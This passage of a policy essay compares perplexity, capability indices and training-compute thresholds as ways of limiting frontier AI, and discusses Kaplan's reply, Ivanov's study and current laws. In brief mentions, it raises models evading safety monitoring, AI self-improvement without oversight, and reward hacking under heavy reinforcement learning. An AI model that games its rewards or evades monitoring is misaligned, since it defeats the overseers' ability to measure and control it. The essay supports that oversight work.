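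Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, at a cost to its business, and argues that without shared rules cautious companies will fall behind. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke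 it.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

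The evidence comes from comparing loss with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets of data, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

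| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. At the pace Anthropic's leading models improved before Mythos Preview, a gain that size would take more than a year. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

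GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, by more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Perplexity and the index therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, though both are supposed to summarise general capability. The rankings differ because perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning and the index describes the finished product. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

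A single number can limit AI development only if it puts an upper bound on capability, and loss does not. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Companies could also change the number without changing what their models can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists this among Kaplan's objections and mentions training design and test format as ways to do it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, however capable the model is otherwise.

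Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Even if companies used the same text, their losses per token would not be comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

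### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Ivanov made a correction of this kind to estimate how fast models would improve if their perplexity stayed fixed. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of their base models (the versions before further training) and fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on Epoch AI's public ECI from its base model's perplexity and its release date.

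The formula predicts that if two models have equal perplexity, one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was nearly the same whether the test used code, web pages or other text, which makes it less likely that a bias towards code distorts OpenAI's figures.

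Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan expects this and warns that heavier reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path. That is plausible, since a model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developer didn't intend.

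Kaplan instead proposes three measures: a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. The proposal would fix the problem with o1 and o3, but Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight. None of the three measures would reliably reveal an unusual skill at biology or hacking, so they could not replace the direct tests of those skills in the companies' safety frameworks.

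Perplexity would be even less likely to reveal such a skill. It averages over tokens, so it dilutes a narrow skill just as an average over benchmarks does. Suppose 1% of the test tokens come from programs that attack other software, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Its overall loss falls by 0.01, which is less than a month's progress at the 2026 rate. And if the test text is a company's own code, it probably contains very little about viruses or toxic chemicals.

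### Whether capability has a scale

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis raises an objection that applies to every number in this debate. He argues that no measure of AI capability has a proper scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount more of something, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

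Epoch AI's index addresses this problem by converting test scores into units of capability, but the conversion depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumed. Under that curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would change the sizes of the gaps. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

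Measures that rank models similarly can also show very different patterns of progress. On the ECI, progress looks roughly linear. METR's time horizons rise exponentially. If they were a true scale of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all previous progress combined. Lewis compares perplexity to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

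This objection is strong against claims about speed. Cotra and Denain found that loss was falling seven times as fast, but this does not mean that capability was rising seven times as fast. Ivanov's 52% would also change if the ECI's units were stretched at one end. The limit Altman and Brockman want on how far AI may exceed people has the same problem, because it requires measuring the distance between two levels of ability, and perplexity does not measure that.

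A simple threshold is less vulnerable to the lack of a proper scale, because deciding whether a model is above a line requires only the order of the models, which stretching the scale doesn't change. A limit of 0.76 on log-perplexity would stop the same models as a limit of 2.14 on perplexity. Lewis accepts that measures of capability usually get the order roughly right. But the order of GPT-4.5 and o3 depends on the measure, which is a more serious problem for a perplexity limit than the lack of a proper scale.

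### Computation and generality in law

Lawmakers have mostly used the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, which is easier to obtain than perplexity. The European Union's AI Act applies its rules for general-purpose models to those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, and so needs stricter controls, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below that threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

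California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely.

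A specialised but hazardous model can fall outside all three laws. The largest version of Evo 2, a specialised DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion base pairs. Its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of data. That is about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. Evo 2 would probably also fail the tests of generality, since it works only with DNA. A larger model of the same kind could exceed both computation thresholds and still fall outside the laws because it was not general enough.

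Some leading general models may also fall below the threshold. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as the figure for a single training run. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the legal total could be higher. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the disclosure shows how quickly a limit on computation can become outdated as companies learn to train better models with less computation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

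### Screening and diagnosis

The best defence of single numbers is that regulators can use them to decide which models to examine. A company can estimate the computation before training begins and measure loss before it finishes the model. Both cost much less than months of expert testing. They also leave less room for argument than a judgement about whether a model is "dangerous", provided everyone agrees on how to count. Perplexity is measured on the raw model, so later training to refuse harmful requests cannot change the result, though it can lower the score on a hacking test.

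Psychologists make a similar distinction between screening and diagnosis. A school might use a short intelligence test to choose which children should have a full assessment. Some of those children will turn out to have no difficulties, and their assessments will have taken a few hours unnecessarily. Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability only after establishing that the person has trouble with everyday life as well as a low IQ.

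Whether a general score is useful depends on its purpose. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and that eight of those are among the 100 with the highest general scores. A regulator who gives those 100 a full set of tests will find eight of the ten dangerous models, which may justify testing 92 harmless ones. A regulator who skips the tests and relies on the score alone will restrict 92 harmless models and declare two dangerous ones safe.

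Lowering the threshold might not catch those two. If they are specialised programs with very low general scores, or none at all, the regulator could test the top 300 models and still miss both. Similarly, an IQ test would not have detected H.M.'s amnesia.

Screening therefore needs more than one way to trigger a full examination. For AI, one possible trigger is the kind of data a developer uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's training would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about twenty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
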